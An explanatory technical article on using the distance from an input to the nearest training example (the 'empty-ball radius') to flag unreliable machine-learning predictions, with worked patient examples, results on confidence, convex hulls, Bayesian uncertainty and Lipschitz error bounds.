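# Flagging unreliable predictions by the distance from an input to the training data: the largest empty ball

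## What the empty-ball radius measures

The empty-ball radius measures how far an input to a machine-learning model lies from the nearest example the model learned from. If the input and the examples are points in space, it is the radius of the largest ball centered on the input with no example inside. A large radius means the model had no training data near the input, so engineers can use it as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

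Such a warning is useful because a trained model returns an answer for every input, however strange. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, also attaches a confidence to its answer. It computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Practitioners read the largest of these as the confidence. Many deployed systems accept a prediction automatically when that number is high. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that errors made at high confidence therefore pass into use unnoticed.

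The *training set* is the collection of examples from which the model learned, each an input with its correct answer. Measuring the distance between inputs requires writing each one as a list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per number. These numbers can be raw measurements or pixels, but many methods use the model's *feature space*, the space of vectors into which the trained model turns its inputs, usually at its last hidden layer, just before the class scores. ViT-B/16, one of the image classifiers that Shin and Kim study, turns each picture into 768 numbers. The usual *distance* between two points is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

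An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the training data, such as a holiday photograph sent to a classifier of X-rays. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) instead defines it as any candidate input outside the subset on which the classifier trained. Neither definition is equivalent to being far from the training data. A patient from the hospital that supplied the data can have an age missing from the training set, and an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner can be very close to one in the training set.

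The empty-ball radius is a crude measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to missing data or knowledge rather than noise in the outcome itself. For example, if the training set contains nobody of a patient's age, more records might well settle how that patient will fare. But if two patients with identical records fare differently, the difference is noise, and more records will not settle how a third such patient will fare.

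### The definition, and a simpler form of it

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, defines the radius as the largest number ρ such that every training example is at least ρ away from the input. With $x$ for the input and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the training examples, all of them points in the chosen space:

$$\rho(x) = \max\{\rho \ge 0 : \|x - x_i\| \ge \rho \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n\}$$

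This looks like an optimisation problem with $n$ constraints, but two lines dispose of it:

1. A number ρ meets all $n$ constraints exactly when it is no larger than the smallest of the distances, that is, when $\rho \le \min_i \|x - x_i\|$.
2. The largest such number is that smallest distance itself, so $\rho(x) = \min_i \|x - x_i\|$.

The empty-ball radius is therefore the distance to the nearest training example, which people have long used under other names. Computing it means measuring the distance from the input to each of the $n$ training examples and keeping the smallest. Any experiment on nearest-neighbour distance is also an experiment on the empty-ball radius, if it uses the same space and the same distance. A common generalisation is the *k-th neighbour distance*, the distance to the k-th closest training example, which equals the empty-ball radius when k = 1.

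The ball is centred on the input that needs a prediction. In the similarly named "largest empty sphere" problem in computational geometry, the task is to search among the points for the centre that gives the largest empty sphere.

### Four patients

Yousefzadeh illustrates the idea with a clinical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90, then applied to a 40-year-old. The arithmetic is easier to follow with only four training patients, aged 5, 10, 80 and 90, and age as the only input.

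| New patient's age | Distance to the patients aged 5, 10, 80, 90 | Empty-ball radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 2, 72, 82 | 2 |
| 40 | 35, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| 45 | 40, 35, 35, 45 | 35 |
| 100 | 95, 90, 20, 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 115, 110, 40, 30 | 30 |

The 40-year-old has a radius of 30 years and the 100-year-old a radius of only 10. By contrast, a cruder check that tests whether the new age falls between those of the youngest and oldest training patients passes the 40-year-old and flags the 100-year-old. (In more dimensions, the counterpart of that age range is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all training examples.) The main advantage of the radius is that it catches the 40-year-old. The region between 10 and 80 is a *knowledge gap*, a region without training examples, and such gaps can lie in the middle of the data or at its edge.

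Inside the gap, the radius peaks at 35, for a 45-year-old. Beyond the oldest patient, it grows without limit. A 120-year-old and the 40-year-old both have a radius of 30 because the radius measures distance but not direction, so it can't by itself distinguish a gap in the data from the region outside it. If an input moves by some distance, its radius changes by at most that distance.

The formula uses neither diagnoses nor predictions. If the two elderly patients had opposite outcomes, every number in the table would stay the same. When the distances are measured in a feature space, the model affects the radius because training shaped that space, but the formula still doesn't use the model's prediction for the input.

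### Why the model's own confidence is no substitute

Suppose the two children in the training set responded to treatment A and the two elderly patients to treatment B, and a simple model scores B above A by 0.1 for every year of age over 25, and A above B by 0.1 for every year under 25. For the 10-year-old the scores differ by 1.5, which softmax turns into a confidence of 82% in treatment A. The 40-year-old is also 15 years from the switching point, so the model's confidence in treatment B is also 82%, even though the 10-year-old was in the training set and has a radius of 0, while the 40-year-old is 30 years from the nearest example. For the 100-year-old, the confidence in treatment B is 99.9%.

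That last figure reflects a general property of ReLU networks, a very common family whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, it moves outward along a straight line from the origin and, because there are only finitely many regions, eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the scores grow linearly, the top class's lead over the others grows with them, and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%. The proof holds for almost every direction and needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear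 parts in a region.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output alone can identify these inputs. Neither rescaling the scores before the softmax nor adding a reject option helps. They note that the theorem concerns unbounded spaces, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is also about inputs far from the training data, so it does not establish that confidence must be high at age 40.

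The same paper contains a result in the other direction, and the empty-ball radius appears in it under the symbol $r_{\min}$. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds each class score as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training example, and a bump fades as $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ at distance $d$. With $K$ classes, the confidence in every class is within ε of the uninformative value $1/K$ whenever

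$$r_{\min}^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)},$$

where α is the largest total difference in weights between any two classes. For the four patients, take γ = 0.01 and let each patient's bump favour that patient's own treatment by 2.5, so that α = 10. With two classes and ε = 0.05 the condition comes to a radius of at least 21.6 years. The 40-year-old, at 30, meets it, and the network's confidence there is almost exactly 50%. The 100-year-old, at 10, does not, and gets about 72% for treatment B. So there are models whose confidence does fall as the radius grows, but ordinary ReLU networks are not among them, and Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) took up that problem with a classifier whose confidence drops to near uniform away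 from the training data. That means building a different model. The radius can sit beside a model that already exists.

Shin and Kim give a more local reason for using more than the confidence. Confidence is a single number computed from the feature vector, so at any input it changes fastest along one direction in feature space. Small moves at right angles to that direction leave it unchanged to a first approximation. In ViT-B/16, 767 of the 768 dimensions are at right angles to it, and an input can drift away from the training data along any of them with hardly a change in confidence. They caution that the direction of fastest change differs from input to input, and that a signal confidence misses need not be useful.

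*RAT* (2025) uses a different radius, the *robust radius*, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches. Unlike the empty-ball radius, the robust radius signals an unreliable prediction when it is small, because inputs near the boundary are more likely to be on the wrong side of it. The 10-year-old and the 40-year-old both have a robust radius of 15 years, so a check based on it would treat them alike.

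### Which failures the radius can catch

Yousefzadeh lists four ways in which a classifier can go wrong, and the radius is aimed at the last of them.

- **Confusion between separable classes.** The training examples of two classes keep apart, but the input falls close to the boundary between them. Distance to the boundary is the natural measure here. The radius may be small or large.
- **Confusion between overlapping classes.** Examples of both classes lie mixed together. The input can have close neighbours on every side, and so a tiny radius, and still be a toss-up.
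- **Excessive extrapolation.** The input lies too far outside the convex hull. The word "excessive" matters, because Yousefzadeh's earlier *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) cites findings that in standard image datasets all test images fall outside the hull, so some extrapolation is normal. The radius does grow out there, as it did for the 120-year-old.
- **Knowledge gaps.** The input is far from every training example, possibly well inside the hull. This is the 40-year-old.

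The radius misses much of the first two failures. Yousefzadeh does not propose it as a complete detector and combines the separate concerns into a single ambiguity score. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) makes a similar division. It ranks test inputs by how likely the model is to misclassify them, using one score for how close a rival class comes to the predicted one and another for how sparse the predicted class is around the input. The method needs the second score because the first misses inputs where no rival class comes close but hardly any training examples in the region support the prediction.

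Yousefzadeh argues for the radius in the 2023 preprint but does not test it. In the abstract, Yousefzadeh promises to "demonstrate" that a single measure may detect a considerable portion of a model's mistakes on familiar inputs, adversarial inputs (those altered to fool the model) and out-of-distribution inputs. The Results section reads, in full, "To be added. Stay tuned." The preprint's public record lists only one version, dated 11 December 2023, and there appears to be no follow-up on the measure. Any empirical support for the radius must therefore come from work on nearest-neighbour distance.

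### Two numbers for judging a flag: AUROC and FPR95

Most of that work reports AUROC or FPR95, both of which are easy to compute by hand for a small example. Suppose we score 20 familiar inputs that the model did not train on and 5 out-of-distribution inputs by their empty-ball radii. Of the familiar inputs, 18 have radii below 3, and the other two have radii of 4 and 12. The out-of-distribution inputs have radii of 3.5, 6, 15, 20 and 30.

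*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs. The input at 3.5 outranks 18 familiar inputs, the one at 6 outranks 19, and each of the other three outranks all 20. So 97 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.97. Only the order matters, so measuring the radius in months instead of years would not change the AUROC.

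*FPR95* is the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Here 95% means 19 of the 20, so the threshold is 4. One of the five out-of-distribution inputs, at 3.5, is below the threshold, so the FPR95 is 20%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is an out-of-distribution input that the flag missed. The flag misses one in five of these inputs even though the AUROC is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

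Both numbers depend on how a bad case is defined. Many papers count out-of-distribution inputs as bad cases, as in this example. Others count wrong predictions, whatever the input's source. Shin and Kim stress that detecting a confident mistake on a familiar kind of input is a structurally different task from detecting an anomalous input. A high AUROC on one task is no evidence of a high AUROC on the other.

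## Why predictions can fail between clusters of data

A prediction can fail in a knowledge gap because training hardly constrains the model there. Training adjusts a model until its answers are close to the correct ones at the training examples, but many different functions can achieve that about equally well and still disagree between the examples. Since the gap contains no training examples, which of these functions the model learns depends on the type of model and how engineers train it.

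### A line that fits the data and misses in the gap

The four patients aged 5, 10, 80 and 90 are enough to show this. Suppose the model has to predict a risk score, and the true score (invented for this example) is

$$y = \left(\frac{\text{age} - 45}{40}\right)^2,$$

which is zero at age 45 and rises towards both ends of life. The four training patients then have scores of 1.00, 0.77, 0.77 and 1.27. An engineer who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

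$$\hat{y} = 0.949 + 0.00201\,(\text{age} - 46.25).$$

The line is almost flat, and its errors on the four training patients are 0.13, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.23. New patients fare as follows.

| New patient's age | Between the youngest and oldest training patients? | Predicted score | True score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 40 | yes | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 45 | yes | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
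| 100 | no | 1.06 | 1.89 | 0.83 |
| 120 | no | 1.10 | 3.52 | 2.42 |

The error for the 40-year-old is more than three times the largest training error. Testing the line on held-out patients from the same two age groups wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the line fits those groups well.

The gap makes the prediction unsupported, but it may still be right. If the true score were 0.95 at every age, with some noise, the line would be nearly perfect at age 40. We can't tell from the four training patients whether the true score is constant or follows a parabola. A parabola fits them exactly and the line fits them to within about 0.25, yet the two differ by 0.92 at age 40.

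The radius is 30 years at age 40 and 10 years at age 100, so it ranks these two patients' errors correctly, unlike the check on the age range. But the errors are almost equal, so the radius understates the error at 100 relative to the one at 40. The radius is also 30 years at age 120, where the error is 2.42, compared with 0.92 at age 40. Bounding the error from the radius requires an extra assumption about how fast the true function and the model can change.

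### Testing whether an input is inside the convex hull

The convex hull consists of every weighted average of the training examples, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. An input $x$ is inside the hull exactly when some weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i x_i = x, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

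This is a linear programme, meaning that every constraint is linear in the unknowns. It has nothing to maximise, so the solver only has to determine whether a solution exists. In $d$ dimensions, it has $n$ unknowns and $d + 1$ equations.

Either answer comes with a proof that is easy to check. For the 40-year-old, weights of 4/7 on the 10-year-old and 3/7 on the 80-year-old give an average of exactly 40. If no such weights exist, there is a direction in which the input lies further out than every training example. For the 100-year-old, that direction is greater age.

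Checking each variable's range separately misses some inputs that the hull test flags. If the training patients are either young and light or old and heavy, a young and heavy patient passes both range checks but is outside the hull. The hull test still fails on the 40-year-old because it ignores how far away the averaged examples are. An input halfway between two examples is inside the hull however far apart they are.

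### In many dimensions, almost every input is outside the hull

Machine-learning researchers often call prediction inside the hull *interpolation* and prediction outside it *extrapolation*, and many assume that models do well at the first and badly at the second. ("Interpolation" can also mean fitting the training data exactly.) Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this assumption fails for modern data because new inputs are almost never inside the hull.

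To see why, suppose we draw $n$ training examples and a new input uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.

1. Suppose the new input $x$ is inside the hull, so that $x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$. Multiplying both sides by $x$ gives $\|x\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \, (x \cdot x_i)$. The right-hand side is a weighted average, so at least one example has $x \cdot x_i \ge \|x\|^2$.
2. For that example, $\|x - x_i/2\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - x \cdot x_i + \|x_i\|^2/4 \le 1/4$. So $x$ is within 1/2 of the point $x_i/2$.
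3. The whole hull therefore fits inside $n$ balls of radius 1/2. Each has $2^{-d}$ of the volume of the original ball, so the probability that $x$ is inside the hull is at most $n/2^d$.

With 50,000 examples, this limit is above 100% in 10 dimensions, so it rules nothing out. It falls to about 5% in 20 dimensions and about 0.005% in 30. In 100 dimensions, a 50% chance would require at least $6 \times 10^{29}$ examples.

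Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi for this. As they state it, the probability tends to 0 as $d$ grows if $n$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if $n$ is above it. The first half is consistent with the calculation, but the second half can't be right as printed, because at twice the threshold the probability is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-d/2}/d$, which also tends to 0. The threshold seems to belong to a related question, whether every sampled point lies outside the hull of the others. The correction strengthens their case, since staying inside the hull takes even more data than they claim.

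Real data do not fill a ball uniformly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. In one experiment, they used the 512-dimensional feature space of ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet photographs, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the dimensions at random. For the small pictures in the CIFAR collection, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, the share inside the hull was 92% in 10 dimensions, 21% in 20 and 0% in 30. For ImageNet, with a million training images, it was 90%, 26% and 1%. The share can't be higher in all 512 dimensions than in 30, because an input inside the hull in all 512 is also inside it in any 30 of them.

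Even if a few underlying factors, such as pose and lighting, generate most of the variety in images, new images may still fall outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues tested synthetic data that lay along a one-dimensional curve winding through many dimensions. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contained the curve.

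So flagging every input outside the hull in feature space would flag practically all inputs, including the great majority that a good classifier gets right. The distance to the hull is more informative. Yousefzadeh reports that test inputs usually lie outside the hull by no more than 30% of its diameter, and for some models by less than 5% in feature space. But this distance is zero everywhere inside the hull, so it can't be used to detect gaps there.

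### Distance matters more than being inside

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted the geometry but disputed the conclusion, arguing that the raw feature space is the wrong space to examine. If two training points lie on a curved road, the stretch of road joining them is between them in the ordinary sense, but almost none of it lies on the straight line from one to the other, which is their convex hull.

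To find the equivalent of position along the road, he trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, on that layer's output. When he fed the reconstructions back into the classifier, between four and eight numbers were enough to keep its accuracy. In spaces with so few dimensions, the vast majority of test inputs were inside the hull of the training set.

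Both results can be true because they describe different spaces. Whether a test input counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how many dimensions an engineer keeps, so hull membership is an awkward basis for warning about unreliable predictions.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether hull membership predicts mistakes. With the data compressed to 16 dimensions, about half of the test inputs were inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. He fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that used hull membership and the distance to the nearest training example (the empty-ball radius) to predict whether the classifier would be right. The distance provided most of the predictive power. Inputs inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, and inputs just outside the hull but close to an example were likely to be classified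 correctly. The effect of hull membership varied across networks and data sets.

This directly supports the radius, but the networks were small, and the pattern did not hold for some distance measures in the weakest ones, the simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The test inputs also came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment compares sparse regions with dense ones and has no large empty gap like the one between ages 10 and 80.

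### Why the model's confidence can stay high in a gap

Hein and colleagues' result on ReLU networks doesn't cover gaps in the middle of the data, but a bound in Yousefzadeh's 2023 preprint does. Under that bound, a classifier's confidence is high wherever its decision boundaries are far away, whether or not there is training data nearby.

The bound concerns the last layer of the network. Let $x$ now be the feature vector, and let $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ be the score of class $k$, out of $K$ classes. Suppose the model predicts class $i$ and the nearest decision boundary is at least δ away. Let $m = \min_{j \ne k} \|w_j - w_k\|$ be the smallest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes.

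1. The scores of classes $i$ and $k$ are equal on a flat surface, whose distance from $x$ is $(z_i - z_k)/\|w_i - w_k\|$.
2. That distance is at least δ for every rival class $k$. On reaching the surface, $i$ no longer has a strictly higher score than $k$, so a straight path from $x$ to the surface must meet a decision boundary on arrival or earlier.
3. The predicted class therefore leads every rival by at least $\delta\|w_i - w_k\|$, which is at least $\delta m$.
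4. Softmax confidence equals $1/\big(1 + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{-(z_i - z_k)}\big)$. Each of the $K - 1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-\delta m}$, so

$$\text{confidence} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\delta m}} \ =\ \frac{e^{\delta m}}{e^{\delta m} + K - 1}.$$

Yousefzadeh derives this formula differently, from a version that replaces $m$ with the weight difference between the predicted class and the class across the nearest boundary. The proof of that version assumes that the class across the nearest boundary has the second-highest score. Yousefzadeh correctly notes later in the same preprint that it need not, and when it doesn't, the version can fail. Suppose there are three classes, and the predicted class leads one rival by 5 and the other by 1. If the weight differences are 10 and 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 away, so the nearest boundary belongs to the rival that is further behind.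 The actual confidence is 73%, but that version gives a lower bound of 98.7%. The bound with $m$ still holds because it uses the smallest weight difference for every rival.

Yousefzadeh gives the example of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For this model $m$ is 0.876, so an input at least 3 from every boundary has a confidence of at least 60%. To guarantee 90%, $e^{0.876\delta}$ must be at least 81, which requires a distance of about 5.0 (the preprint prints 5.07). The average distance to the boundaries is 5. The hull of the training set has a diameter of 10.4, compared with 110 for the whole feature space, which leaves a lot of room for inputs far from both the training data and every boundary.

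The preprint also gives an upper bound on the confidence of inputs close to a boundary. For the same model, an input within 0.42 of a boundary can't have a confidence above 60%. Together, the bounds tie confidence to the distance from the boundaries. Neither formula includes the training examples, which affect confidence only through the learned weights.

If the clusters on either side of a gap belong to different classes, a boundary has to run somewhere between them, and confidence will dip there. In the treatment example from the previous section, the boundary was at age 25 and the scores moved apart by 0.1 per year of age, so confidence was below 90% within 22 years of the boundary. If they moved apart by 1 per year, that zone would shrink to 2.2 years on each side, and confidence would be high across most of the gap. If both clusters belong to the same class, no boundary needs to cross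 the gap.

### Overconfidence between clusters in Bayesian networks

One response is to use a model designed to estimate uncertainty. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its prediction averages the outputs of networks with weights drawn from this distribution, and the spread of those outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. The spread should be wide in a gap, for the same reason that the line and the parabola give different predictions at age 40.

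Computing the right distribution exactly is infeasible for most networks, so engineers approximate it. One popular method, *mean-field variational inference*, gives every weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this approximation can be badly overconfident between clusters, and that the usual tests had missed this overconfidence.

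Researchers usually pick test examples at random from the whole data set, so most of them are close to training examples. Foong and colleagues instead built *gap splits*. They sorted the data by one input variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two outer thirds. They repeated this for each input variable, so a data set with 14 input variables gives 14 splits. They scored models by average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true answer. Higher is better, and a confident error lowers the score sharply.

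The table gives scores on three of the nine data sets for networks with one hidden layer. The ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The *linearised Laplace approximation* is an older Bayesian method that models how the weights depend on each other.

| Data set and split | Ordinary network | Mean-field | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, random | −2.82 | −2.82 | −2.83 |
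| Power, gap | −2.84 | −2.88 | −2.89 |
| Energy, random | −1.02 | −0.75 | −0.82 |
| Energy, gap | −67.81 | −42.43 | −6.49 |
| Naval, random | 5.75 | 6.04 | 6.40 |
| Naval, gap | −885.51 | −1961.52 | −15.66 |

On the naval data, the mean-field network had one of the better scores on random splits but the worst on gap splits, behind even the ordinary network. The Laplace approximation also got worse on gap splits, but by far less. These averages are noisy (the standard error for the mean-field network on the energy gap splits is 24), but the noise is too small to explain a fall of nearly 2,000.

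On seven of the nine data sets, including power, the gap splits lowered the mean-field score by about half a point or less. The drop was small because the middle of the data behaved much like the data outside it. A flag that fired on every gap would have raised many false alarms on these data sets. A gap in one variable may also have left many test examples fairly close to training examples overall, since the split ignores the other variables.

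Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, then proved that part of the problem is unavoidable in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The proof is simplest for *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off hidden units at random and measures how much the output varies. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the random weights are independent, so their variances add:

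$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[v_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[c].$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight on hidden unit $i$, $c$ is a constant term, and $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and the variance is convex because it is a sum of convex terms. Along a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never rises above the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must therefore be low everywhere on the line between them. If the weights were correlated, the formula would gain terms that can be negative, and the variance could be higher between the clusters than at either one.

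For mean-field networks the result is slightly weaker. The variance at a point in the gap can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, but this holds only along certain lines, such as a line through the origin when the point is closer to the origin than either end is. Better training can't remove either limit. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't seem to have this defect, because two accurate reference methods, feasible only on small problems, gave a much larger spread between the clusters than at the clusters themselves.

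Foong and colleagues showed the consequences by using uncertainty to decide which data to collect. They started with 5 examples from the naval data and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted variance. For a reference method, a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network, the final error was 0.04, against 0.12 when examples were chosen at random. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, against 0.15 with random choice. Choosing by that network's variance had added no examples from many clusters, including all those nearest the middle of the data.

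### Whether deeper networks fix this

The theorems cover only one hidden layer, and most networks in use are deeper. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that depth removes most of the need for correlated weights, because several layers of independent random weights, multiplied together, behave as if the weights were correlated. They prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match practically any distribution of predictions, given enough units.

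They also tested the idea in small networks of about 1,000 weights, where the extra error from assuming independence was large with one hidden layer and almost disappeared with more. On ImageNet, methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy and log-likelihoods.

Both groups agree about one hidden layer, and both have proofs that two are enough in principle. They disagree about whether training finds the good solutions, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show this. Foong and colleagues measured the spread along a line between two clusters and compared it with the Gaussian process. Mean-field and dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started a network from a solution with the right spread in the gap, further training removed that spread. Depth did reduce the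 damage in the data-collection experiment. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network's choices were about as good as random ones, with errors of 0.31 and 0.32.

The ImageNet comparison is weak evidence about gaps between clusters, because its test images come from the same source as the training images. The measurements by Foong and colleagues are more relevant to a flag that has to work in those gaps, although they come from small problems with few input variables.

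More recently, in fluid dynamics, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of estimating uncertainty on inputs outside the training data in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. A Gaussian process was the most accurate. A *deep ensemble*, here 40 separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty, was about as accurate outside the training data and had the best log-likelihood in both test cases. Monte Carlo dropout was the least accurate. Grogan and colleagues use "out-of-training" only for regions that the training data do not surround, so their comparison is more informative about the edge of the data than about gaps inside it.

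The success of the Gaussian process is encouraging for the radius, because the two are closely related. In its common form, a Gaussian process assumes that the outputs at two inputs a distance $r$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where ℓ is a length scale. With noise-free data and a single training example at distance $r$, the variance of its prediction is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right),$$

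where $\sigma^2$ is the variance before seeing any data. Further examples can only lower it. If $r$ is the empty-ball radius, the formula is therefore an upper limit on the variance, and a small radius guarantees a small variance. The reverse doesn't hold, since several examples at the same distance can together pin down the answer better than one.

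## What the radius says about the size of the error

The Gaussian process formula assumes a particular correlation between the outputs at nearby inputs. A simpler assumption also limits the error itself: the true answer changes by at most a fixed amount $L$ per unit of distance. The smallest such $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the true function. Under this assumption, a small radius guarantees a small error if the model fits the nearest training example well. A large radius allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one.

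### An upper limit on the error

Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the model, and $x_i$ the training example closest to the input $x$, at distance ρ. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $g$ by at most $M$.

1. Between $x$ and $x_i$, the model's output changes by at most $M\rho$.
2. At $x_i$, the model is wrong by its training error, $e_i = |g(x_i) - f(x_i)|$.
3. Between $x_i$ and $x$, the true answer changes by at most $L\rho$.

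By the triangle inequality, the error at $x$ is at most the sum of the three:

$$|g(x) - f(x)| \ \le\ e_i + (L + M)\rho.$$

In the invented risk-score example, the true score changes by |age − 45|/800 per year of age. This rate is at most 0.069 between ages 5 and 100, so $L = 0.07$ is valid there. The simplest model copies the score of the nearest patient. It has zero training error and gives the same output at $x$ as at $x_i$, so its error at $x$ is at most $L\rho$. The straight line from the previous section has $M = 0.002$.

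| New patient's age | Radius | Copying: limit | Copying: actual error | Line: limit | Line: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 30 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 120 | 30 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.42 |

For the 40-year-old, copying gives a score of 0.77, so the limit of 2.1 means the true score is between −1.33 and 2.87. Every true score from age 5 to age 100 is in that interval, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. For the 100-year-old, the limit of 0.7 is close to the actual error.

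At age 120, both limits are wrong. The true score changes by 0.094 per year there, so $L = 0.07$ is too low, and the calculation does not show this.

The argument requires $L$ to hold only on the straight line between the nearest example and the input. Between ages 10 and 40 the slope never exceeds 0.044, which would lower the limit for the 40-year-old to 1.3. But an engineer with only the four training patients can't know that.

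### No predictor can guarantee less

A better model can't reduce the worst-case error below $L\rho$. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting how cells respond when biologists turn a gene's activity up or down, includes a short proof that uses the empty-ball radius as the hard case.

Suppose the true answer is zero at every training example. The true function could then be either $f_+(z) = L\rho(z)$ or $f_-(z) = -L\rho(z)$. Both satisfy the limit $L$ because the radius never changes by more than the input moves, and both are zero at every training example because the radius is zero there. At the input $x$ they differ by $2L\rho(x)$. Any predictor gets the same training data in both cases and so returns the same answer, which must be wrong by at least $L\rho(x)$ for one of them.

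The result also holds for the four patients, although their scores aren't zero. The score at a new age can differ from each patient's score by at most $L$ times the distance between the two ages. At age 40, the 10-year-old's score gives the tightest limits, −1.33 and 2.87. A curve through either value can fit all four patients and respect $L = 0.07$, so no predictor can guarantee an error below 2.1 there.

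Different training outcomes could greatly narrow the range. If the 10-year-old had a score of 0 and the 80-year-old a score of 4.9, the score would have to rise by exactly 0.07 every year, and the 40-year-old's score would be exactly 2.1. The radius would still be 30, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. It can therefore greatly overstate our uncertainty.

### Estimating L from data

In practice, the engineer doesn't know $L$. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two training examples. If the data have no noise, this estimate never exceeds the true $L$ and is usually lower. Among the four patients, the steepest slope is 0.05 per year, between ages 80 and 90. Using $L = 0.05$ would imply that copying gives an error of at most 0.5 at age 100, but the actual error is 0.63.

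Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, correct for this statistically. They collect extra samples, draw many batches of pairs from them and record the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima, and use that upper end plus a safety margin as their estimate. Each estimate is meant to be high enough with a probability of 97.5%. The method needs three such estimates, so the overall guarantee holds with a probability of about 93%, though this figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

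They also estimate a more useful constant, which limits how fast the difference $f - g$ between the truth and the model changes, rather than limiting each separately. This constant is at most $L + M$, and it can be far smaller if the model follows the truth closely.

The samples have to come from the region where the guarantee will apply, and Knuth and colleagues restrict that region to balls around the training data. They note that the constant $L$ can be larger outside it. This is a serious problem in the middle of a wide gap, because bounding the error there requires a value of $L$ where there are no data. The bound is most trustworthy at small radii, which wouldn't trigger a flag.

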